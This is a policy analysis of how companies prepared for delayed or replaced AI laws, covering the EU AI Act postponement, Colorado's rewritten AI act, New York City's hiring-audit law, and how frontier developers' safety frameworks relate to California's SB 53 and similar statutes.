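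| Littler | August and September 2025 | 402 executives, in-house lawyers and personnel staff across Europe | How prepared is your organisation to comply with the act? | 18% very prepared; 20% not at all |
| Lai and colleagues | Two weeks ending 11 March 2026 | 15 professionals, mostly in research, consulting and IT | How much time goes into mapping and validating legal duties such as the AI Act and the GDPR? | 47% under 10 hours a month |
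| Ethisphere | June and July 2026 | 134 organisations, most of them large and multinational | Which rules and checks cover your team's AI use, and how ready are you to answer questions about it? | 85% have a written AI policy; 32% monitor or audit use; 11% feel very prepared |
| Littler | August and September 2026 | Nearly 500 executives, in-house lawyers and personnel staff across Europe | Which steps have you taken to prepare for the act? | 93% at least one; about 25% have assigned responsibility for compliance |

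Companies' answers about concrete steps are more useful here than their answers about how prepared they feel. In the Deloitte poll, 36% of respondents considered their company well prepared, but only 26% were dealing with the act intensively, and 54% had no task force, department or project for it. Some of the confident companies may have used little AI. Others probably didn't know what the law would require, since it was only two weeks old. The poll also has a large margin of error, at more than eight percentage points.

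In Littler's 2025 survey, 20% of respondents were not at all prepared for the AI Act, the same share as in its 2024 survey of nearly 630 people (Littler, 2024). The Commission proposed a delay after both surveys, so the proposal can't explain why preparation stalled between them. Companies may have expected a postponement because of the lobbying, but they were also slow to prepare for the EU's new pay transparency law. Only 24% of the same employers felt very prepared for that law, compared with 21% a year earlier, although governments had to put it into effect by June 2026.

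Littler also asked the respondents who were at least somewhat prepared what they had done. Of these, 51% had reviewed or updated their policies on AI use, and 47% had identified their legal duties. Fewer were training staff (40%) or carrying out internal audits or risk assessments (34%), and 29% had assigned responsibility for compliance. The most common steps were those that need the fewest people. This could be a sign of symbolic compliance, but a company sincerely trying to comply would also begin by reading the law and writing a policy.

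The survey by Lai and colleagues is too small to show how much work companies in general were doing. The 47% figure represents seven of the 15 respondents, and only a third of the 15 worked in high-risk contexts. The researchers recruited respondents through existing networks, so people already interested in the act were probably more likely to answer. Less than five months before the legal deadline, only one respondent's organisation had fully implemented and monitored the act's requirements.

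The survey's comments are more useful than its percentages because they suggest an explanation that the three accounts leave out, which is that companies may have too few people to do the work. One participant's main difficulty was finding capacity for the act while meeting daily delivery pressures. Practitioners in separate interviews described the work as a best-effort activity rather than a structured process. Such companies have not necessarily made a calculated decision to wait, and if they are short of staff, a later deadline helps only if managers use the time to free people up. The amount of work companies expect could add to the problem. In Bitkom (2026), 93% of the German companies affected by the act expected it to take fairly or very high effort, though that figure doesn't measure how much work they had done.

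Ethisphere's survey took place after the May agreement, when companies could be fairly sure of the delay. It found that far more organisations had set rules for AI use than checked how staff used it. While 85% had a written policy and 78% kept a list of approved AI tools, only 32% monitored or audited how staff used the tools, and 15% required staff to document AI-assisted work. Almost a quarter felt unprepared to answer questions from a regulator, an auditor or a board member about their team's AI use.

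This is roughly what the theory of symbolic compliance predicts. However, Ethisphere asked about AI inside ethics and compliance departments, and much of that use may fall outside the high-risk rules. Without an earlier survey of the same organisations, nobody can tell whether the gap was widening or closing when the deadline moved. The gap could also reflect the higher running cost of monitoring.

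Ethisphere also asked what held back responsible adoption of AI. Only 2% of respondents named regulatory uncertainty, while the leading answers were inaccurate output and the exposure of confidential data. The 2% figure doesn't measure how many companies paused compliance work, though Ethisphere infers from it that compliance teams aren't waiting for Brussels. A team could adopt AI tools enthusiastically and still postpone its compliance work because of the new deadline.

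Littler's 2026 survey comes closest to measuring what changed. Irish Legal News' *Littler Survey shows European employers face uncertain outlook* reports that 93% of respondents had taken at least one step to prepare for the act, but that no single step had been taken by a majority. A quarter had assigned responsibility for compliance. The 2025 figure of 29% isn't directly comparable, because Littler had put that question only to the 80% of respondents who were at least somewhat prepared. If none of the others had assigned responsibility, the 2025 share of all respondents was about 23%.

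On that estimate, the share of employers with someone responsible for compliance barely changed across the postponement. The comparison is rough because Littler didn't necessarily question the same companies, and in 2025 some of the least prepared may have appointed someone but not been asked about it. About a fifth of the 2025 respondents were also based in the UK, where many employers have no duties under the act. Even so, the figures give no sign that employers abandoned what little preparation they had made.

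The survey results don't show much progress either. Meanwhile, companies' use of AI was growing quickly. The share of Littler's respondents that had cut jobs because of AI rose from 13% to 28% in the same year, and 94% now used AI in personnel or employment law work. If the number of people responsible for compliance stayed about the same while AI use expanded, each had more to oversee.

### Did the delay reward waiting?

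The postponement removed the immediate risk of a penalty for companies that had done nothing by the summer of 2026. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money up to 16 months before the law required it, while their slower competitors can now wait for the finished standards and do the compliance work once. On this view, the EU rewarded companies that waited or lobbied, and gave every company a reason to prepare less for the next deadline.

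Experts told Bertuzzi that early movers gain advantages and that companies might be better off preparing despite the pause. One advantage may be commercial, as Sharma argues in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not* that business customers will keep asking their AI suppliers for evidence of compliance whatever the legal date. Sharma runs a company in the field, so this is informed opinion rather than a measurement of what customers do.

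The legislators argued instead that, because standards and authorities were late, compliance would have cost too much to justify keeping the original date. The earlier worked example supports this argument for work that is specific to the law and that a company may have to redo. A developer with no standard to follow was probably sensible to put off its technical file for certification. Bitkom welcomed the new date as an improvement in legal certainty.

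The lack of technical standards explains inaction by developers better than inaction by deployers. A deployer of a high-risk system mainly has to assign people to oversee it, keep records of its use and inform workers. Standards would help with some of this, but an employer doesn't need them to list its AI tools or put someone in charge, so their absence can't explain why about three-quarters of the employers Littler surveyed had nobody responsible for compliance. The lack of regulators might explain a little more, since employers in many countries had no authority to ask for advice.

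The delay probably affected companies differently. It spared developers from building to standards that didn't exist, but it excused deployers from work they could have done without those standards. A narrower postponement might have helped developers without excusing deployers, by delaying certification but keeping the original date for oversight and record-keeping. That would have caused other problems, because deployers rely on developers for instructions and documentation.

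The size of each effect is unknown. None of the survey results above directly measures whether companies paused projects or cut budgets because of the delay. The surveys also counted the steps companies took rather than the money they spent, so a company that halved its testing budget in January 2026 but kept its policy and compliance officer could have given Littler the same answers as one that cut nothing. The large surveys mostly reached employers and compliance staff rather than the developers of high-risk systems, who had the most expensive work to postpone.

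The act's different deadlines would allow a better test. Some developers of generative AI also sell high-risk systems, so they had to start marking the output of new generative systems as AI-generated in August 2026, while their high-risk duties moved to December 2027. If these companies kept funding the marking work but cut work on the high-risk rules after November 2025, the postponement would be the most likely cause, because general budget pressure should have affected both.

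## What became of preparations for US state laws that were delayed or replaced?

Colorado removed several duties when it replaced its first AI act, so a company that had prepared for that act could find that part of its work no longer had a legal purpose. The replacement keeps about half of what the first act required of companies using AI. The EU, by contrast, kept most of the duties when it postponed its high-risk rules. Nobody appears to have measured how many companies had prepared for Colorado's first act, or what they did with that work after the repeal. New York City's hiring law did take effect, but researchers found few employers that had published the audits it requires.

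### A law with changes promised from the start

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the first act "with reservations" on 17 May 2024. In his signing letter, he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and urged changes before the duties began in February 2026, as reported in The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). Earlier that month, he had told reporters that the long run-up left "ample time" for improvements, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). TechNet, a technology trade group, said it would keep working with Polis and the legislators to improve the law.

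Companies therefore had reason to doubt from the day Polis signed the act that its wording would last, but less reason to doubt that Colorado would regulate automated decisions in some form. In the earlier worked example, these conditions favour starting an inventory of AI systems and putting off work that depends on the exact text. The bill's sponsor had planned an identical law with a senator in Connecticut, but that state's governor threatened a veto, so companies couldn't spread the cost of Colorado's particular requirements over two states.

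In August 2025 Colorado's legislature delayed the start of the state's AI Act to 30 June 2026. Within days, Gordon (2025) told employers in *Lawmakers Tee Up Colorado AI Act For Scaling Back* that the law might be cut back. The governor then convened a task force of business and consumer interests, which spent six months on a new framework, according to Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

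xAI sued over Colorado's AI act on 9 April 2026, arguing that the act would force developers to change their models' outputs to suit the state's views, according to Squire Patton Boggs. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April and argued that the act required developers to discriminate by race and sex, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) still advised employers to prepare as though the act would apply on 30 June. The court paused enforcement on 27 April, and Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. An employer that took the advice had at most three weeks before much of the work lost its legal purpose. The advice was still reasonable, because the deadline was two months away and the legislature had not yet repealed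 the act.

The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association backed the replacement bill at a Senate committee hearing on 5 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026). The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, union representatives and Consumer Reports asked for amendments, but no listed witness opposed the bill outright. Companies may therefore have more reason to expect this act to last than they had with the first, although xAI's lawsuit could still stop it.

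### What the second law still uses

The table compares a hypothetical employer's duties under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) and *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The employer has 200 staff, uses software to score job applicants, and had finished a full compliance programme by early 2026.

| Part of the programme | 2024 act | 2026 act | Use of the earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
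| Duty of care | Reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination | None, though other discrimination law still applies | No longer needed for this act |
| Risk-management programme | Yes, with regular reviews and updates | None | Optional |
| Impact assessment | Every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change | None | Optional in Colorado |
| Review for discrimination | Every year | None | Optional |
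| Website statement on systems and risks | Yes | None | Little |
| Report to the attorney general | Within 90 days of finding discrimination | None | None |
| System inventory | Needed in practice for the assessments and website statement | Needed in practice to find covered systems | Keep, with new legal labels |
| Notice before a decision | Normally sent directly to the person | A prominent public notice is enough | Keep and simplify |
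| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's part in them, and the data used | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days; more on request | Keep and rewrite |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, on request | Keep |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable | Keep, perhaps with more training |
| Records | Assessments, for three years after the system's last use | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision | Keep the storage, change the contents |

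Six of the twelve parts are still useful under the new act, and they mostly deal with the person affected by a decision. The act dropped the duties to look for discrimination across many decisions. For example, an employer must tell a rejected applicant that software played a part, but it no longer has to check whether the software rejects women or older applicants more often.

This complicates the earlier distinction between reusable and law-specific work. An employer could use what it learns from analysing a hiring system for bias under any law, but Colorado stopped requiring the analysis. Reusable work like this continues after a repeal only if the company still wants it or something else requires it. Notices have little use outside the law, but a company can adapt its old ones to the new text.

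The inventory needs more revision than the table suggests. The new act covers automated decision-making technology, a wider category than AI. Zoe Argento, a lawyer at Littler, says this includes long-established tools that some companies may not regard as AI, according to Law Week Colorado's *AI shifts compliance landscape* (2026). The first act covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in a decision. The new act covers any output that affects the decision and is more than a trivial factor, which is probably an easier test to meet, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The new act also removes the first act's exemption for many banks. A bank that never prepared because it was exempt may have new duties, although some notices it already sends under federal credit law can count towards them.

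The duty to provide human review also survived, and it may take more work than before. The 2024 act didn't define human review, but the new definition requires a reviewer who has training and the authority to override the decision, considers the primary evidence, and doesn't simply accept the system's output. An employer that had assigned a junior recruiter to confirm the software's score would have to change that. But employers can refuse a review that isn't commercially reasonable, which may be a lower standard than technical feasibility.

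Developers keep most of their duty to document systems for customers. They must describe intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations, but no longer have to explain how they tested a system for discrimination. The new act covers only "known" limitations, while the first also covered reasonably foreseeable ones, so a developer that tests less may have less to disclose. However, the new act also ends the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general, which removes one reason to avoid looking for it.

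The law firm Goodwin argues that companies may keep testing anyway, because developers and deployers can no longer use contracts to shift the blame for their own discrimination. This is a prediction about an act that had not yet taken effect.

The 2024 act required companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, but its replacement dropped this requirement. Colorado then passed a separate chatbot law that requires such disclosure for conversational services, also from 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. A company that deleted its chatbot notice after the repeal may have to restore it.

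### A new date with weak enforcement behind it

Uncertainty continued after the replacement because the attorney general still had to write the detailed rules. The first draft appeared on 11 August 2026. According to Byte Back (2026), it extended duties to developers in the middle of the supply chain and set out in detail what counts as influencing a decision and what counts as meaningful human review. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) concluded that the draft would create more work than the statutes suggested. A company that had started preparing in May based on the statute alone would have had to revise its plans.

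A revised draft followed on 6 October, about two weeks later than the attorney general's office had planned. At the end of the month, technology, banking and other business groups pressed for changes and criticised the short time for implementation (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the duties start at least 12 months after the final rules, or that the state phase them in or allow a grace period. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw said gave businesses nothing concrete to plan around.

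Other features of the law also lower the expected penalty for a company that isn't ready in time. The attorney general must normally give the company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if he thinks a correction is possible. The legislature gave his department $46,190 to implement the act in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department can also use its existing staff, but the sum doesn't suggest that legislators expected many investigations.

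The court's pause also continues beyond the new start date, unless the court changes it. Under the order from the US District Court for the District of Colorado, xAI has 28 days after the final rules to request its injunction, and the pause covers violations up to 14 days after the ruling on that request. If the attorney general adopts the rules on 31 December and xAI takes all 28 days, the pause will cover violations until 11 February 2027 even if the judge rules immediately. The ruling would probably take longer.

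R, the cost of being late in the earlier formula, could therefore fall below the cost of preparing. Deliberate delay is still risky, because the attorney general does not have to offer the 60-day correction period to a company that knowingly or repeatedly breaks the act. Managers who decide in writing to ignore the law until they receive a notice might create evidence against themselves. The pause also covers only the AI acts, so ordinary discrimination law remains in force.

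Better evidence may become available from January 2028, when the attorney general must begin reporting each year how many actions he has brought and how many companies failed to correct a violation in time. Both this reporting duty and the correction period are due to expire at the start of 2030.

### What employers reported doing

In the best available survey, which covers the whole United States, Littler (2026) questioned more than 300 executives, in-house lawyers and personnel staff. Of these, 68% reported a formal policy on AI use at work, compared with 38% that had a specific policy a year earlier. Doubt about the law evidently didn't stop employers from writing policies during that year, when Colorado postponed its act and President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws.

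Practices that need more continuing work were less common:

| Measure | Share of employers |
|---|---|
| Formal policy on AI use | 68% |
| Formal review or approval of AI tools | 55% |
| Committee responsible for AI oversight | 45% |
| Checks on outside AI vendors | 45% |
| Limits on AI for certain functions or decisions | 41% |
| Training on legal, compliance or ethical risks | 25% |
| No measures | 13% |

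This pattern fits symbolic compliance, but it also fits companies that had only recently begun. Growing use of AI could explain the new policies even without a state law, since an employer has reason to write one if its staff paste confidential files into a chatbot. Many of the policies probably concern employees' use of such tools and barely cover the hiring systems Colorado set out to regulate. Large employers did more (79% had a policy and 70% had a review process), but they generally have bigger legal departments.

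In its survey a year earlier, Littler (2025) found that 31% of employers, and 47% of technology organisations, were increasing their use of AI or planned to because of laxer enforcement or expected deregulation. These figures measure adoption, so they don't show that employers cut safety work. But a company that uses more AI with the same number of reviewers has less oversight of each system.

AI law seems to have had little effect on most employers so far. Littler reports that only 30% of respondents to a separate survey said AI policy changes had affected their business in the past year. In the 2026 survey, 84% expected to be affected within the next 12 months. Companies might answer this way either because they were waiting for firm legal duties or because they had no systems covered by the laws.

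None of these results separates employers covered by Colorado's act from the rest. No study appears to have compared how many assessments Colorado companies and similar ones elsewhere completed before and after May 2026. The state hasn't provided this evidence either. The summary of the May hearing contains no estimates of compliance costs, and Crenshaw complained that the attorney general had published no quantitative analysis of the rules' costs. Vendors of hiring software would know whether customers stopped asking for bias tests after the repeal, but none seems to have released figures.

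### New York City's law took effect, and little was visible

After the delays to New York City's Local Law 144 ended, *Null Compliance* found published bias audits at only 18 of 391 employers, even though employers had had more than a year and a half to prepare.

Because outsiders can't tell which employers the law covers, the true rate of compliance with the duty to publish the audit could be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 employers used covered tools, to 100%, if only the 18 that published it did.

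Weak enforcement, which the state comptroller later criticised, helps to explain why the range stayed so wide. The city acts only on complaints, and rejected applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know the employer used. A fixed start date had removed doubt about whether the law would apply, so the lesson for Colorado and the EU is that a settled date may not produce much visible work if nobody checks for compliance.

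Employers can also change how they use a tool so that the law no longer covers it. Argento told Law Week Colorado that most of the new AI laws don't apply to companies with adequate human intervention. That intervention could improve decisions if recruiters start reading applications that software used to reject, or it could be a formality in which they approve the software's ranking.

Having a person sign off as a formality is less useful for avoiding Colorado's new act, since software that scores or ranks people can be covered even when a person makes the final decision. But the act exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer, so an employer could avoid it by replacing scores with summaries, which may have biases of their own.

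### Can companies count on federal preemption?

President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a process to discourage and challenge state AI laws. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that the order created a task force to bring lawsuits and that the administration proposed federal legislation in March 2026. According to Littler, the proposal asked Congress to set a national standard and displace state laws that impose "undue burdens". An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration needs the courts or Congress to act.

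xAI's lawsuits against state AI laws have had mixed results. The parties agreed to the pause in Colorado, so it didn't depend on a judge accepting the constitutional arguments. In California, xAI sued in December 2025 over a law on disclosing training data. The trial court refused to block that law and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. A company that stops preparing when a lawsuit is filed therefore risks being unready if the law takes effect.

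Congress looks even less likely to provide relief. Argento had already called the chance of a national framework passing soon "very, very low". Democrats then won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. A bill like the ten-year moratorium that Republicans sought would then need Democratic votes, and a Democratic bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. A compromise could still replace state laws with federal duties, but companies would probably need some of the same inventories and records to meet them.

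The federal threat may have influenced legislators more than companies. Goodwin notes that federal pressure has not slowed states in passing AI laws, but lists it among the concerns behind Colorado's rewrite. If so, the order helped weaken a state law that neither a court nor Congress had displaced.

### The strictest state, the common core, or neither

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's new act. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), California's rules require notice before a business uses such a system and, unlike Colorado's, let people opt out beforehand and ask how the system works whatever the outcome. California also still requires risk assessments. But the two laws cover different companies and systems. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls their thresholds "vastly different", and California's rules apply only to businesses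 that its general privacy law covers.

Colorado's repeal wasted less work for a company covered in both states, because the company could base the impact assessment California requires on the one it had prepared for Colorado. Colorado's 2024 act had encouraged such reuse by accepting reasonably similar assessments made for other laws. In the earlier worked example, starting early was worthwhile above a 29% chance that the law would apply if the work was mostly reusable, and above a 67% chance if it had no other use. A national employer that saw a 50% chance of Colorado's act applying therefore had good reason to begin its assessments, while an otherwise identical company that operated only in Colorado was better off waiting.

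Argento expects most large employers to build their programmes around California's standards. This is plausible, because one programme is often simpler to run than a different one in each state. But no state is the strictest on every point. California offers the opt-out, Colorado offers human review after an adverse decision, and New York City requires an independent audit. An employer that wanted to meet the strictest version of every duty would have to combine all three.

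Morrison Foerster's advice on Colorado's new act is closer to a set of preparations that would be useful under several laws. The firm recommends that companies map their systems, document them, prepare notices, handle corrections and human reviews, check their contracts and keep records. Apart from the contract check, a company would have needed most of this under the 2024 act too, and much of it would help in California. The list doesn't include testing for discrimination, which Colorado no longer explicitly requires. A company that took only these steps would lose little if the law changed again, but it could miss the discrimination that Colorado passed its first law to prevent.

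The surveys can't show which of these strategies companies have chosen, because Littler didn't ask which state's law their programmes followed. From January 2027, one sign will be whether national companies offer people in Colorado the opt-out that only California requires. The most common measure now is a general policy, which may not follow any state's law closely. Almost a third of employers don't have one, though some of them may have no system that these laws cover.

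## Do frontier developers' safety frameworks depend on the law?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a frontier safety framework more than a year before any statute required one. The law therefore can't be the only reason the frameworks exist, but it may influence their contents. All three companies have rewritten their frameworks since 2023, while legislators were passing, vetoing and amending bills on the same subject. They made the largest changes mainly for reasons other than American statutes, though European rules seem to have added some content.

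### Frameworks before the statutes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first of these frameworks in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out "AI Safety Levels", each with safeguards matched to how dangerous a model could be. If the safeguards fell behind, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. OpenAI issued a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December. In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third frontier company to adopt such a policy, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

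Governments were already pressing developers to publish safety frameworks without passing laws. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Meta published its framework on time, but xAI had only a draft by then and finished its policy in August. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, lists twelve developers with published policies, including Meta and xAI.

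| Date | Legal event | Framework |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | | Anthropic, version 1.0 |
| December 2023 | | OpenAI, trial version |
| May 2024 | | Google DeepMind, version 1.0 |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | |
| October 2024 | | Anthropic, version 2.0 |
| February 2025 | | Google DeepMind, version 2.0; Meta's first framework; xAI's draft |
| April 2025 | | OpenAI, version 2 |
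| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models apply | xAI's finished policy |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
| January 2026 | SB 53 applies | |
| February 2026 | | Anthropic, version 3.0 |
| April 2026 | | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
| May 2026 | | OpenAI's separate framework for legal duties |
| July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |

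SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models follow a written safety protocol and hire auditors every year, and barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of mass harm. If the frameworks had existed only to prepare for the bill or to head it off, the companies could have let them lapse after the veto, but none of the three did. Anthropic published a new version 16 days after the veto, and Google DeepMind did so within five months. This is weak evidence that the law didn't matter, because the companies had good reason to expect another bill and had also made the promise in Seoul.

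### What the statutes ask for

After the veto, a group of experts recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and this became the basis of SB 53. The law requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but the developer largely decides which tests to run and what results would stop a release. The developer must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

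New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The governor signed it only after agreeing on changes with legislators. Under this procedure, according to KPMG, the original text becomes law and a second bill then amends it, so a developer reading the act in December 2025 knew that parts of it would soon change. The changes brought the act close to California's law, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the result as harmonising directly with existing rules.

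*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's amended act also dropped a requirement to hire outside auditors, after months of negotiations in which industry had a strong influence. Illinois enacted a similar requirement in July 2026, the first of its kind in the country, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A developer that had stopped preparing for audits when New York dropped the requirement would have had to start again.

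| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Computing operations used in training | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ |
| Who decides the framework's content | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, for risks the code lists |
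| Outside checks | No audit duty | Audit duty removed | Yearly audit | Outside testing, with exceptions |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state | Report to the state | Report to the state | Report to the EU's AI Office |

The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and the computing thresholds from Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The EU's lower threshold covers more models. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show in another way that it meets the act's duties. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

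New York's amendments made work done for California more useful, whereas Colorado's second act dropped much of what companies had prepared for under the first. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. In terms of the earlier worked example, a framework is mostly reusable, so a developer loses little by writing one early even if it doubts that any particular state's law will last.

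The statutes also required little that was new to the leading companies. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. Such a law has more effect on a developer that has no framework, or that would otherwise withdraw its framework when it became inconvenient.

### What the companies weakened, and when

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, before any of these laws applied. The 2023 version had covered persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI added that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set conditions for doing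 so, including publicly acknowledging the change.

Anthropic made the better-known change on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 began to apply. Version 3.0 of its policy dropped the commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, reports that some demanding safeguards became "industry-wide recommendations", including RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop most ordinary operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. The promises Anthropic gave up were about future models, and GovAI stresses that the company didn't lower any safeguard it already had in place.

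The same revision that weakened Anthropic's promise about what it would do in an emergency also strengthened its promise to explain itself. The company committed to publishing Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also contains rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. SB 53 did not require this outside review.

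The timing suggests that SB 53 neither caused the retreat nor prevented it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. He would have started around February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed the law. He also pointed out that the policy had always let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself.

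Anthropic gave competition as its reason. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Critics were not persuaded, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the revision as a matter of trust and asked how far the company had broken its promises. Competition is a plausible motive, but it was also the most respectable one Anthropic could give, and a company that simply found the promise burdensome could have given the same explanation.

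Further revisions quickly followed, and by 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the changes since the previous report new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps to develop novel biological and chemical weapons. A changed threshold isn't necessarily weaker, but an outsider checking whether the company kept its word first has to work out which version was in force at the time.

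Google DeepMind, by contrast, tightened security in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April. According to the newsletter analysis cited above, the update raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups or other non-state attackers. The analysis also describes the new governance section as thin and notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement. No American statute set a security level, so the law explains this improvement no better than it explains Anthropic's retreat.

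### What the law added

The law's influence is easiest to see in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of California's law and the EU's code and published on 28 May 2026. OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework as a separate document for practices that go further than the law. OpenAI (2026) called the older framework the foundation of its approach when it announced the new one.

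The legal document covers the same four dangers that the EU's code requires every signatory to assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation. The last overlaps heavily with persuasion, which OpenAI had removed from its own framework a year earlier, so European rules seem to have brought that subject back.

OpenAI brought back less on manipulation than the heading suggests. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, it describes three tiers of capability with examples of each. It gives no such tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". This could be symbolic compliance. OpenAI also has a serious argument that monitoring how people use a model catches influence campaigns better than testing the model before release. Readers would need to see OpenAI's records to judge whether it does this monitoring.

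Google DeepMind also added harmful manipulation to its framework, in version 3.0, about ten weeks after the EU published the code. In its post about the update, Google DeepMind (2025) said it would make "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", a phrase close to the code's wording. But in the version 3.0 text, the company set no acceptable-risk criteria for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, because it considered its thresholds for this too exploratory.

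These additions are small compared with what the companies had already written for themselves, but they are the clearest case of a law changing a framework's content. They came from the one set of rules that lists specific risks.

### Does a duty to keep promises discourage making them?

A law can require specific safeguards, or it can require developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. The first approach treats every company alike, but legislators have to know which safeguards work, and their choices may be out of date within a year. The second draws on what companies know. John Bailey defends it on these grounds in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets. He argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can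 follow.

The second approach can penalise developers for making stronger commitments. Suppose one developer promises to stop training at a certain danger level and another promises only to "consider appropriate measures". If both continue training past that level, only the first has broken its framework, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to adopt the second developer's vaguer wording.

The companies seem to have responded by putting their legal commitments and their other safety commitments in separate documents. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as the one that applies under California's SB 53, so the law probably doesn't require it to keep a promise that appears only in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, and Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "voluntary", which helps explain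 how it could drop the pause commitment so soon after the law took effect. Separate documents let a company keep ambitious goals public without much legal risk, but the state can then enforce only the more cautious document.

One rule in OpenAI's legal framework sounds firm. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented". However, OpenAI decides what level is acceptable, using what it describes as a holistic judgement of all the evidence. A regulator could more easily prove that OpenAI skipped the assessment than that it reached the wrong conclusion.

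Fear of fines is unlikely to be the main reason for such caution. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and its framework duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a fine for one violation would be less than 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. Embarrassment, investigations and private lawsuits could do more harm.

A duty to publish can also make it harder for developers to weaken their safety commitments. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its legally required safety framework has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons, and it may not make materially misleading statements about whether it follows the framework. It can therefore no longer drop a promise quietly. But these rules set no minimum standard, so a company may weaken its framework every year if it explains each change.

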